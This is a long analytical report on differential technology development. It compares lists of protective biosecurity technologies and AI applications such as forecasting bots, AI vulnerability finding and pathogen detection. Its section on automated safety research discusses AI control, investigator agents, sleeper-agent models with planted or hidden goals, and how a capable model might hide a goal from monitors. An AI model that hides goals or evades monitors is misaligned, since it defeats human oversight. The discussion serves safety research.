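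*Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, a forum post, quotes von Neumann's alternative, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Moving a protective technology forward by a year could be one of those decisions, so his alternative leaves more room for reordering technologies than it first seems to.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

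Much of their evidence comes from simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, had both developed irrigation, currency and professional armies.

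They argue that nuclear power is not a real counterexample, because countries could restrict it and use other sources of energy. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many states built them. They do consider human cloning a real exception so far, but weak evidence, because it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

Drago replies that this reasoning is unfalsifiable. If people decline to develop something, a determinist can always say that it didn't offer a decisive advantage. This objection seems fair for cloning but not for simultaneous invention, which historians can check. Drago counters the evidence from simultaneous invention with the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, and the Greeks, who built an analogue computer whose complexity nobody matched for well over a thousand years.

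Simultaneous invention also doesn't fully support Barnett and colleagues' argument. It suggests that stopping one inventor won't delay a technology for long, which is a good argument against relying on bans. But some technologies don't depend on each other (as Drago writes, "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields"), and simultaneous invention doesn't show which of them must come first.

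Economic incentives may push technologies into a certain order, but those incentives change. Clancy describes economic models in which people put more of their research into safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while survival matters as much as before. The share of research spending that goes to health has in fact been rising.

Even the determinists' own figures leave some room to act. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They cite this as evidence that invention quickly follows feasibility. But if a danger and its protection become feasible at about the same time, a two-year lag is long enough for either to come first.

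The argument that the timing of technologies is hard to change is strongest where one technology needs another. Nobody could have built a telescope before learning to make lenses, however much money they had. If a protective AI application needs a more capable general model than any that exists, funders can't make the application arrive before that model. They can only prepare so that people start using the application soon after the model exists.

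## Which protective technologies the lists name, and how they rank them

Most of the protective technologies listed since 2002 do not need better AI, so funders can start on them now. These technologies include masks, vaccines, disease monitoring and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The early lists are a sentence or two long. Bostrom named some technologies in 2002, and others in 2019, to illustrate his principle. Longer lists came later from people who wanted to fund or start projects. In January 2022 Snyder-Beattie and Alley described six areas of work against catastrophic pandemics in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*. At the end of February the Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $5,000 for each new idea it added to its list of projects. It gave an early detection centre as a model entry. *10 big projects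 for reducing bio x risk*, written in about 2026, is by a member of the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

The table leaves out AI applications. It applies the 2022 definitions of safety, defensive and substitute technologies to every list, although most of the writers did not use those labels.

| List | Main dangers | Technologies named | Kind | How the list sets priorities |
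|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Nanotechnology, engineered pathogens | Nanotechnology defences; vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors, diagnostics; intelligence augmentation, information technology, surveillance | Mostly defensive; the last three fit no single kind | Favours technologies that help against many threats |
| Bostrom, 2019 | Any invention that could devastate civilisation | Outbreak monitoring, detection of secret weapons programmes | Defensive | Favours "predominantly protective" technologies, in no order |
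| Snyder-Beattie and Alley, January 2022 | Catastrophic pandemics, especially engineered ones | Early detection, protective equipment, medical countermeasures, sterilisation, refuges; also a stronger bioweapons treaty | Defensive | Most entries should cut the risk by about 1% or more; medical countermeasures on hold |
| Future Fund, February 2022 | New pathogens | Early detection centre (model entry) | Defensive | Prizes for new ideas |
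| Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022–2024 | Climate change as the model; synthetic biology and AI | Low-emission energy | Substitute | Sorts technologies by kind, in no order |
| Sandberg, about 2023 | Pathogens, escaped engineered organisms, quantum computers | Screening of DNA orders, universal vaccines, biohazard detection, genetic containment, quantum-safe encryption | Safety and defensive | Gives criteria but no order |
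| *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, about 2026 | Engineered pathogens, including some that could persist outdoors | Mask stockpiles, tests of DNA screening, home cleanrooms, home-made respirators, particle sensors, food stockpiles | Mostly defensive | Expressly in no order |

Most of these technologies are defensive, probably because people can wear a mask or take a vaccine without the cooperation of whoever made the pathogen. Outside energy, the lists name few safer substitutes, although a good one could remove the reason for doing something dangerous. One entrant in the Future Fund's competition suggested developing safer alternatives to research that makes pathogens more transmissible or deadly.

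### How the fears of the day shaped the lists

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth. His examples of protective technologies accordingly began with defences against nanotechnology.

By 2019 he was recommending disease monitoring and the detection of weapons programmes instead. Sandberg mentions nanotechnology only as one of the problems a safe superintelligence might help solve. Nanotechnology defences seem to have disappeared from the lists because attention moved to pathogens, which laboratories can already engineer, not because anyone found a defence against replicators.

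Bostrom suggested that engineers could prevent accidents by making nanobots depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or by designing them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. Sandberg recommends similar precautions for genetically modified organisms. One approach, called xenobiology, is to give an organism a different genetic code from the rest of life, so that it can't pass its genes to wild species. Such an organism might outcompete natural ones, however, and Sandberg wants researchers to guard against that too. He also mentions Safe Genes, a US military research programme on ways to block or reverse gene editing and to clean up "spills" of modified organisms.

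The 2022 lists came after two years of COVID-19. The Future Fund justified its detection centre by pointing out that the virus had spread widely before people detected it.

About half of the projects in *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk* address a newer concern, mirror bacteria. Nobody has made these bacteria, which would consist of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. They would probably evade many immune defences and have few natural predators, and they might permanently contaminate soil, water and air.

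One project to protect against that danger is a tested guide to turning a bedroom into a cleanroom with fans, filters, tape and blankets. The target is for untrained households to cut all particles up to ten micrometres across a thousandfold, and to maintain that for a week. In rough tests with only tape and towels, the writer's colleagues cut the particles that are hardest to filter about thirtyfold. The two figures cover different particle sizes, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but the method is not ready. Another project is to enlarge food stockpiles by more than a quarter, because outdoor farming might be impossible for a year or longer.

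Protective equipment appears in the earliest and most recent lists, and disease detection and vaccines each appear in several. This agreement would be more impressive if the writers had worked separately. Bostrom and Sandberg were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the 2022 paper was developed at the same institute. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues disclosed that Open Philanthropy was funding Sandbrink's doctoral research. Snyder-Beattie co-wrote the January 2022 list and now leads the Coefficient Giving team behind the later one.

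Public lists may also favour protections that are safe to discuss. When Snyder-Beattie and Alley published their list, a reader asked why nobody had produced one several years earlier. Another replied that refuges and sterilisation are much less risky to discuss publicly than antivirals or vaccines. Others thought the field had needed time to work out what to do. If the explanation about risk is even partly right, a technology's absence from a public list is only weak evidence that specialists think it unimportant.

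### The dispute over surveillance

Surveillance is the most contested technology on the lists. In 2002 Bostrom saw a strong initial case for pursuing it "as vigorously as possible", because it could make many kinds of regulation easier to enforce.

In 2019 Bostrom described an extreme form of surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones record continuously. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police.

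He thinks a society might need something like this if an invention made it easy for one person to destroy a city. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people worldwide) would do so whatever the punishment. But a government could also use such a system to crush all opposition, which is one reason Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

The funders' lists contain a much narrower kind of monitoring. Snyder-Beattie and Alley suggest that a team could search scientific publications, job advertisements and equipment supply chains for signs of a secret weapons laboratory. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* also covers this work and microbial forensics, which helps investigators trace a pathogen's origin. These methods target laboratories instead of whole populations, so most of the objection doesn't apply to them. But they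 would probably miss someone working at home with common equipment, which is the case Bostrom designed the panopticon for.

He also listed milder measures, such as background checks on staff in certain laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. These measures would help most in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, when only people with special training and equipment could use it.

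### Criteria without a ranking

These lists give reasons for preferring some technologies to others, but none ranks its technologies by importance. Bostrom's 2002 ranking covers dangers, and he offered it more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

One reason is that some technologies reduce many threats at once. Bostrom especially wanted to promote these, which is sensible when nobody knows which threat will come first. Snyder-Beattie and Alley apply the same idea to biological threats. A government can stockpile good masks in advance because they work against any airborne pathogen, including unknown ones, whereas a smallpox vaccine is of little use against a new virus.

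They also consider whether an attacker could get around the protection. Antibiotics work against many bacteria, but someone could engineer a resistant strain. It is much harder to engineer a microbe that can pass through a physical barrier or survive bleach or ionizing radiation. This is a large part of their case for better protective equipment and physical sterilisation.

Sandberg puts more weight on how directly a technology acts on the danger. Directness sometimes conflicts with breadth. Intelligence augmentation, for example, might help with almost every danger on Bostrom's list, but only if people used their greater intelligence well, and it would also make attackers more intelligent. Masks are direct and fairly broad, which may be why they have stayed on the lists.

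Neglect is another common reason. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk* counts about 160 people worldwide who work full time on reducing existential risk from biology. Snyder-Beattie and Alley expected public health authorities to neglect detection of engineered pathogens in particular, because they don't look for threats designed to evade ordinary tests.

The more important field may not be the more neglected one. Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought AI might be 10 to 100 times more important than biosecurity for the long-term future, but that biosecurity might be much easier to solve. The biosecurity team's funder later judged, in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, that biosecurity was probably the more neglected of the two at the margin. Both judgments could be true, and an extra person may achieve more in the less important field if it has far fewer people and easier problems.

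The protective technology also has to be reasonably safe itself. Snyder-Beattie and Alley included medical countermeasures among their six areas but were not ready to recommend them for large projects in general. As an example of the risk, they cited platforms that use engineered viruses to deliver a product, which raise the same dual-use problem that Sandbrink described.

One plan was for a company to develop a protective suit cheap enough for the US government to buy 100 million of them. A rival country might interpret such a purchase as preparation for biological war and start an arms race, so the company was advised to sell the suits worldwide. This would show that their purpose was defensive and would also protect more people.

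Snyder-Beattie and Alley come closest to a numerical standard. They thought that most of their projects could reduce catastrophic biological risk by about 1% or more in relative terms. If the chance of a catastrophe this century were 1%, a project that just met this standard would lower it to 0.99%. The standard may exclude trivial projects, but it does not distinguish a project that removes 1% of the risk from one that removes 20%. The figures are also guesses, as they said they had not investigated the details thoroughly.

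A real ranking would require people to score each technology on all of these criteria, and they might disagree a great deal. There was some sign of this in the Future Fund's competition, where the judges picked six winners. Three of the six had appeared publicly, and one reader found that none of those three was among the 75 entries with the most votes from forum users. Timing may explain some of this, because early entries had longer to collect votes. But the judges and voters mostly had similar aims, and they still chose different projects.

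### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order a piece of DNA by entering its sequence on the website of a company that makes the molecule and mails it to them. Someone trying to build a virus could do the same. To prevent this, the company can check who the customer is and compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens before making anything.

Screening DNA orders is one of the most direct protections on the lists, because it applies at the step where a design on a computer becomes a physical pathogen. Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, told Wiblin (2026) that even a superintelligence trying to make a biological weapon would have to get the DNA from somewhere. Under the 2022 paper's definitions, screening is a safety technology because it changes how companies supply DNA.

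Sandberg wants screening that goes beyond lists of known pathogens, and recent work suggests that such lists may not be enough. In 2025 scientists further trained an AI model on about 15,000 genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and used it to design new ones. Many of the new phages worked in the laboratory. According to Moulange, the most unusual differed by 7% from anything known in nature.

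These viruses do not infect people, and a sequence that is 93% the same as a known one is probably still easy to recognise. But if designers create sequences less like natural ones, screening software will have to predict what a sequence does as well as check what it resembles.

Screening also needs to cover nearly all suppliers, because a buyer can order from any company that doesn't screen. Even if five companies each catch a dangerous order 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a buyer who tries all five has about a 41% chance of getting the order past at least one of them, unless the companies warn each other.

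Benchtop synthesis machines create another gap in screening, because a laboratory that prints its own DNA sends no order for a company to check. Sandberg expects that screening will need further innovation to cover these machines. In 2019 Bostrom preferred to restrict the machines and have a few closely monitored companies supply DNA as a service. Restricting the machines would also make screening at those companies more effective, because fewer laboratories could bypass it.

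In January 2025, Langenkamp's *Five Tractable Biosecurity Projects You Could Start Tomorrow* described five DNA screening projects that he and another researcher, Tessa Alexanian, wished someone would take on. About a year later, according to *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, occasional audits had found worrying holes in suppliers' safeguards, and the results had influenced companies and governments. But almost nobody was doing permanent, systematic red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers to look for weaknesses.

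The writer wants a full-time team to be testing suppliers in several countries by mid-2027 and making sure they fix the problems it finds. The team would also test other places where an attacker might get help, such as pathogen collections and contract research laboratories. Until somebody runs these tests, nobody can say with much confidence how often screening would stop a determined buyer. The experts who expected mandatory screening and AI safeguards to remove most of the added risk from AI assumed that both would work fairly well.

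### Detecting an unknown pathogen

Most medical tests look for a particular pathogen, so they cannot identify a new one. According to Snyder-Beattie and Alley, the first warning tends to come from an unusually alert doctor who sees strange symptoms and gets negative results for everything else. That may take a long time if the illness resembles flu, and even longer with the kind of virus Bostrom feared in 2002, which would spread for a long while before making anyone seriously ill.

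Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading the genetic material of everything in a sample. Researchers can sequence samples from travellers or wastewater and search the results for anything that looks dangerous, including organisms nobody has seen before. The search is difficult because harmless microbes also leave a lot of unfamiliar genetic material.

In 2022 Snyder-Beattie and Alley proposed a small team that would do this with volunteer travellers from around the world. They thought it could work with technology close to what already existed, for less than $50 million a year. They also thought that even 100 random samples a day could make a big difference in some scenarios.

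To estimate how much warning sampling could give, suppose the number of infected people doubles every three days, the samples represent the whole world, and sequencing identifies the pathogen in every infected person sampled. With 100 samples a day, the chance of having sampled an infected person would reach 50% when about 0.14% of the world's population is infected. This is more than 11 million people, but at the same rate of growth the infection would take another 18 days to reach 10% of the population. Taking 1,000 samples a day would give about ten more days of warning.

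Speed matters nearly as much as the number of samples. Waiting a week for laboratory results would use up more than a third of those 18 days. Travellers may give an earlier warning than this calculation suggests, because they tend to meet more people and carry infections between countries. But the method could miss people who have only just been infected and carry very little of the pathogen.

Several groups had started work on this by 2022. A project called the Nucleic Acid Observatory was developing a similar idea, and in June it hired someone from Google. One of Snyder-Beattie and Alley's readers pointed out that Concentric, part of the biotechnology company Ginkgo, was already working on airport monitoring with a COVID-testing service.

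By about 2026, the Coefficient Giving team member's list of ten projects no longer included detection. The writer explained that several projects were left off because other people were still working on them, and detection may well be one of these. That work was not finished, since Coefficient Giving was still inviting proposals for metagenomic sequencing and other ways to detect unknown pathogens.

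A few weeks' warning is also far too short to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine. It might be long enough to hand out masks, but only if somebody has already bought them. ProEquip, a Coefficient Giving grantee, is working towards a stockpile for essential workers in the United States. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk* sets a target for at least three countries, with a combined population of 500 million or more, to have enough good masks by the end of 2027 to protect all their critical workers for six months.

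## Which AI applications the lists name and how well they work now

The early lists treated AI mainly as a danger. In 2014 Bostrom considered slowing the development of superintelligence, and in 2022 Sandbrink and colleagues named AI alongside synthetic biology as a field whose risks they hoped to reduce. On this view, the technologies worth advancing are those that make AI safer, such as ways to check how a model will behave before its release. Bostrom and Sandberg also hoped that a safe superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, but there is very little a funder could start on to bring that about.

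Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested more practical uses in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). The paper is mostly about making machine-learning systems safer, but they also wanted researchers to use such systems for cyber defence and better decision-making. By 2025 there were lists of protective AI applications, and a related movement, defensive accelerationism, was promoting defensive technology more broadly.

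### Forethought's nine applications

Forethought named nine applications in March 2025, in three groups. Some would help people understand what is coming, others would help them cooperate, and the rest address particular dangers.

*The Launch Sequence* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), contains 16 project proposals, seven of them about security. It partly overlaps with Forethought's list, and the table matches each of Forethought's applications with the closest proposal.

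| Forethought's application | How it might reduce risk | Closest IFP project, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Warns people about new technologies and their strategic effects | None |
| Collective epistemics | Checks facts and rates how truthful other AI systems are | Automated replication of scientific results |
| Philosophy | Helps people avoid catastrophic moral errors | None |
| Negotiation | Finds agreements that every side prefers | None |
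| Treaty verification and enforcement | Lets rivals trust each other to keep an agreement | Verification built into AI hardware |
| Structured transparency | Detects weapon-building without exposing people's private lives | Verification built into AI hardware |
| Automated AI safety research | Helps safety methods keep up with more complex systems | Tests for hidden behaviour in AI models |
| Information security | Makes powerful models harder to steal, and makes it harder for them to escape | Automated code repair; protection of AI developers against hostile states |
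| Pathogen monitoring | Blocks orders for dangerous DNA and detects outbreaks early | Data for detecting new pathogens |

The two lists differ because Forethought and IFP asked different questions. Forethought asked what would help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI, and many of its answers are tools for thinking and bargaining. IFP looked for things that industry would not build quickly enough, so most of its list consists of projects an engineering team could start on, such as a dataset or a secure data centre.

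In January 2026 IFP invited proposals for a new edition. Advanced AI had to be a key part of either the problem or the solution, so some of the suggested projects use no AI, such as disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light and developing nasal sprays that physically block infections. Both would fit on the biosecurity lists alongside masks and cleanrooms.

Forethought does not rank its nine applications, but it recommends that around 30% of the people working on existential risk focus on such tools now. That is a large share for a group of applications at very different stages. IFP's *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to the 2025 collection, advises taking advantage of AI's "jagged frontier", meaning that AI is much better at some tasks than at others. So far, the results are clearest for forecasting and repairing software flaws, and harder to judge for pathogen monitoring and automated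 safety research.

### Forecasting

An AI forecaster takes a precisely worded question about the future and returns a probability, or a range of values if the answer is a number. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, typical questions from early 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March.

People check forecasts by waiting for the outcome and then scoring them. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Some questions are much easier than others, so the useful comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example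 of a perfect record on whether the sun will rise, which would not be impressive.

*FutureEval* (2026), run by the forecasting website Metaculus, compares bots with professional forecasters. Metaculus holds a tournament for bots every four months and has the professionals answer some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of leading bots against the professional team in each season. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

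| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much in more than 90% of such tournaments. The professionals may still have a lead, but if so, it is too small for a tournament of this size to detect.

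Individually, the best people still do better than the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten. The bots that faced the professionals in the spring were those that had finished in the top ten, so some may have got there partly through luck. A government that had to choose its bots before the season started might do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

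The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports the same conclusion but has a different weakness, which is that the institute was reporting on its own benchmark. Less than a year earlier, the best model was still behind. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Always giving the true outcome a probability of 68% would produce roughly GPT-4.5's score, and 72% would produce roughly the superforecasters' score.

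Good Judgment, a company built around superforecasters, objected to the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The objection is reasonable for ForecastBench but doesn't apply to FutureEval, where the professionals forecast in the same season as the bots.

Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In the spring 2026 cup, the bot described in *AI forecasting in 2026* came 33rd out of 1,130, but that rank overstates its performance because only 54 entrants had answered most of the questions. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in September.

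Forethought wants forecasting to warn of new technologies and what they would mean strategically. That is harder than answering most of the tournament questions, which resolve within months and often resemble past events. A forecaster can learn from many earlier quarters of Tesla deliveries, for example, but has no earlier superintelligence to learn from. The 2022 tournament suggested that a good record on short-run questions is weak evidence of good judgement about the long term.

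For short-run questions, AI's forecasting ability no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Somebody still has to decide which questions are worth asking, and people with power have to trust the forecasts enough to act on them. Forethought hopes that a strong public record would create this trust, even between rivals. Forecasting tournaments can supply that record, but they don't ensure that officials will read the forecasts.

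### Finding and fixing software flaws

An AI system that looks for security flaws reads a program's code and reports possible flaws. A good report includes a description of the mistake, an estimate of its severity, an input that triggers it and a suggested repair. Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real and tell the program's maintainers. The maintainers write and release a fix, which protects users only once they install it.

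AI has become very good at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company has been searching widely used open-source programs as part of Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. The running totals on its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) on 2 November were:

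| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The models produced candidate flaws about six times as fast as people reviewed them. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" and has confirmed more flaws than it has the capacity to report. It has sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms.

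The next delay comes from the maintainers, who are often volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97 of them (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November the fixed share had doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed reported flaws had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Over those months, Anthropic reported roughly 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

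This calculation may be too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and fixes take time. Even so, thousands of these flaws remain unfixed months after defenders learned of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model leaves out this delay.

#### Why the published totals differ

Some coverage gives a much lower number of fixes than 629. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cited 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Both 217 and 629 are Anthropic's figures. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of findings marked "fixed" in the company's public ledger of individual flaws, while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. Neither total includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly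 repair in their own products.

The lower count comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he calculated that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between early September and early November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

Garrity also criticised the ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates, taking them as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that reports the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are evidence of an untidy process, but they are little evidence of whether anyone else found the flaws first.

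VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and Garrity concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But we would also expect a low number if defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

#### How many of the findings matter

The security firms reviewed only about 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if somebody had already reported the bug or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

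Maintainers can be much less enthusiastic. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck covered, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity and nine were still awaiting a verdict. VulnCheck attributes these reports to OSS Scanner, Anthropic's newer service, which can send findings to maintainers unreviewed. The reports are therefore a poor test of the 94.2% figure, but they illustrate what happens when maintainers have to check the findings themselves.

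Severity ratings add to the work, because they don't help anyone decide what to fix first if nearly every flaw is rated urgent. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. By Cornelißen's own account, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Checking 120 findings is far easier than checking 38,000, but the result suggests that maintainers respond when reports are few and well supported. The search has led to about 96 fixes, compared with Anthropic's 629, so careful checking has not yet produced as much protection in total.

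#### Less time to fix each flaw

Attackers may be catching up. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is less likely to stay private for months. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90.

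Publishing flaws sooner warns users and puts pressure on maintainers, but it also shows attackers where to look. If a fix takes 60 days, users get it before the flaw is published under the old policy, but under the new one the flaw is public for a month before the fix is ready. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. It also promises to include a fix with its reports where possible and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports.

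It may be easier to remove a whole class of flaws than to repair them one at a time. Many of the published entries on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The Great Refactor, a proposal in IFP's collection, would automate the hardening of important open-source code against such errors. By early 2026 its author, Herbie Bradley, had grants to explore founding a non-profit to do this. The project would still need some human follow-up, because maintainers would have to accept large changes to code they know well.

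### Detecting pathogens

Forethought lists DNA screening and outbreak detection under pathogen monitoring. An outbreak detection system might analyze all the genetic sequences from a city's wastewater and send an alert when an unfamiliar one deserves attention. AI could help because there are far too many sequences for people to examine.

Researchers can test such a system before a real outbreak. They can add sequences from a pathogen the model was not trained on to an ordinary sample and measure the smallest amount it detects. They can also run the model on stored samples from the weeks before a known outbreak. A useful report would give the share of outbreaks detected, the days of warning and the number of false alarms.

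False alarms are likely to be a serious difficulty because dangerous outbreaks are rare. A programme that tests one sample from each of 200 places every day, and wrongly raises the alarm for one sample in a thousand, would produce 73 false alarms a year. If a dangerous new pathogen appeared once a decade and the system always caught it, only one alarm in 731 would be real.

A second test with the same error rate would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. A false alarm would then pass both tests only about once in 14 years. But an unusual harmless microbe might cause a false alarm on both, particularly if they were developed using the same kind of data.

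Forethought gives no detection rates for these systems, so they can't be compared with the forecasting results. A lack of data seems to limit them at least as much as the models do, since even a better model can't detect a virus that nobody has sampled. IFP's 2025 proposal on pathogen detection is about how to generate enough data for AI to detect new outbreaks reliably. Its author, Simon Grimm, is now scaling up sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory.

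Agencies must also be ready to act on an alert. If officials wait three weeks for patients to appear before they trust it, most of the warning time is lost. Forethought also suggests a contact-tracing app that would advise people directly, based on detailed information about each person's exposure. People would have to share that information and trust whoever holds it.

In 2026 IFP proposed also monitoring people who might make a weapon. A non-profit would collect weak warning signs from DNA companies, equipment sellers and AI providers, and pass on the cases that look serious when the signs are combined. This would again be difficult, because attackers are rare. Suppose one customer in a million is planning an attack, and each of three independent warning signs is 20 times as common among attackers as among everyone else. A customer with all three signs is about 8,000 times as likely as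 the average customer to be an attacker, but the chance is still only about 0.8%, which could justify a closer look but hardly an arrest.

### Automating AI safety research

Automated safety research is the application on Forethought's list that deals most directly with AI itself. Forethought mentions three fields. Theoretical alignment studies how an AI could reliably have the goals its developers intend. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a model, and AI control studies how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its developers.

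The hope is that with enough automated research, people could buy more computing power to solve a problem they otherwise couldn't solve in time. This requires automating safety research early relative to the research that makes AI more capable. Otherwise, AI systems may improve faster than people's understanding of them.

IFP has asked for "investigator agents", AI systems that examine another model and try to uncover its objectives. These agents can be tested fairly well, by training a model to have a secret objective and seeing whether the agent finds it. A related proposal in IFP's 2025 collection would have the US Department of Defense lead exercises with attacking and defending teams to guard against "sleeper agents", models that behave well until something triggers them.

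If an agent finds the planted objective in 50 out of 50 such tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of similar objectives. That figure may not hold for a goal that arose by accident during training, or one that a capable model was actively hiding, because such a goal might look nothing like one that a researcher planted. The same problem applies to another of IFP's ideas, an agent that monitors an untrusted model while it works. Its designers can count how many staged attacks it catches, but a real attack may be one they did not think of.

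Safety research is harder to automate than the search for software flaws because its results are harder to check. When an AI reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can run the program to confirm it, but nobody can run a similar test to confirm that a model has no dangerous goals. A theoretical argument for a new alignment method may be even harder to check, since its errors might appear only in systems that nobody has built.

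Forethought gives one example of what abundant AI labour might make possible. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, in whatever direction improves its score. Automated researchers could instead estimate how each possible adjustment would affect the model's goals and choose the better ones. This would take far more work than people could do by hand, and it would need a trustworthy way to estimate those effects, which is a large part of the original problem.

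Experience with software suggests that even good automated safety researchers could produce ideas faster than people can review them. Outside firms reviewed about a sixth of Anthropic's candidate software flaws, although each review was a fairly well-defined task. If automated researchers produced safety ideas as quickly, human experts would probably review a smaller share, and a developer in a hurry might adopt the unreviewed ones. A collection of known subtle mistakes would help people test the checkers.

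### Side effects that the lists admit

Forethought is most worried about the coordination tools on its list, and warns that some of them could help small cliques gain and keep power at the expense of everyone else. A group planning to seize power has to divide the rewards and make sure that nobody defects, and many such plots presumably fail because the members don't trust each other. A tool that helps rival countries keep an agreement could also make conspirators less likely to defect.

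Tools for making binding commitments also carry a risk of extortion. Two countries might let an AI system enforce a treaty so that neither can back out. But a country could use the same kind of system to make a threat it can't withdraw, and then demand concessions. Forethought fears a race to extort opponents in this way. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible threats, the harm follows even though neither wants it.

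Forethought also mentions the possibility of "locking in" choices before humanity is wise enough to make them correctly. This may be a reason to develop the philosophy and forecasting tools before the enforcement tools, though Forethought doesn't propose that order.

Information security has a similar problem that receives less attention. Forethought lists as a benefit that better security would stop powerful models from spreading, leaving fewer developers racing each other. But it would also make it easier for whoever already has such a model to keep everyone else from having one, which is reassuring only if the owner is trustworthy or someone else can hold them to account.

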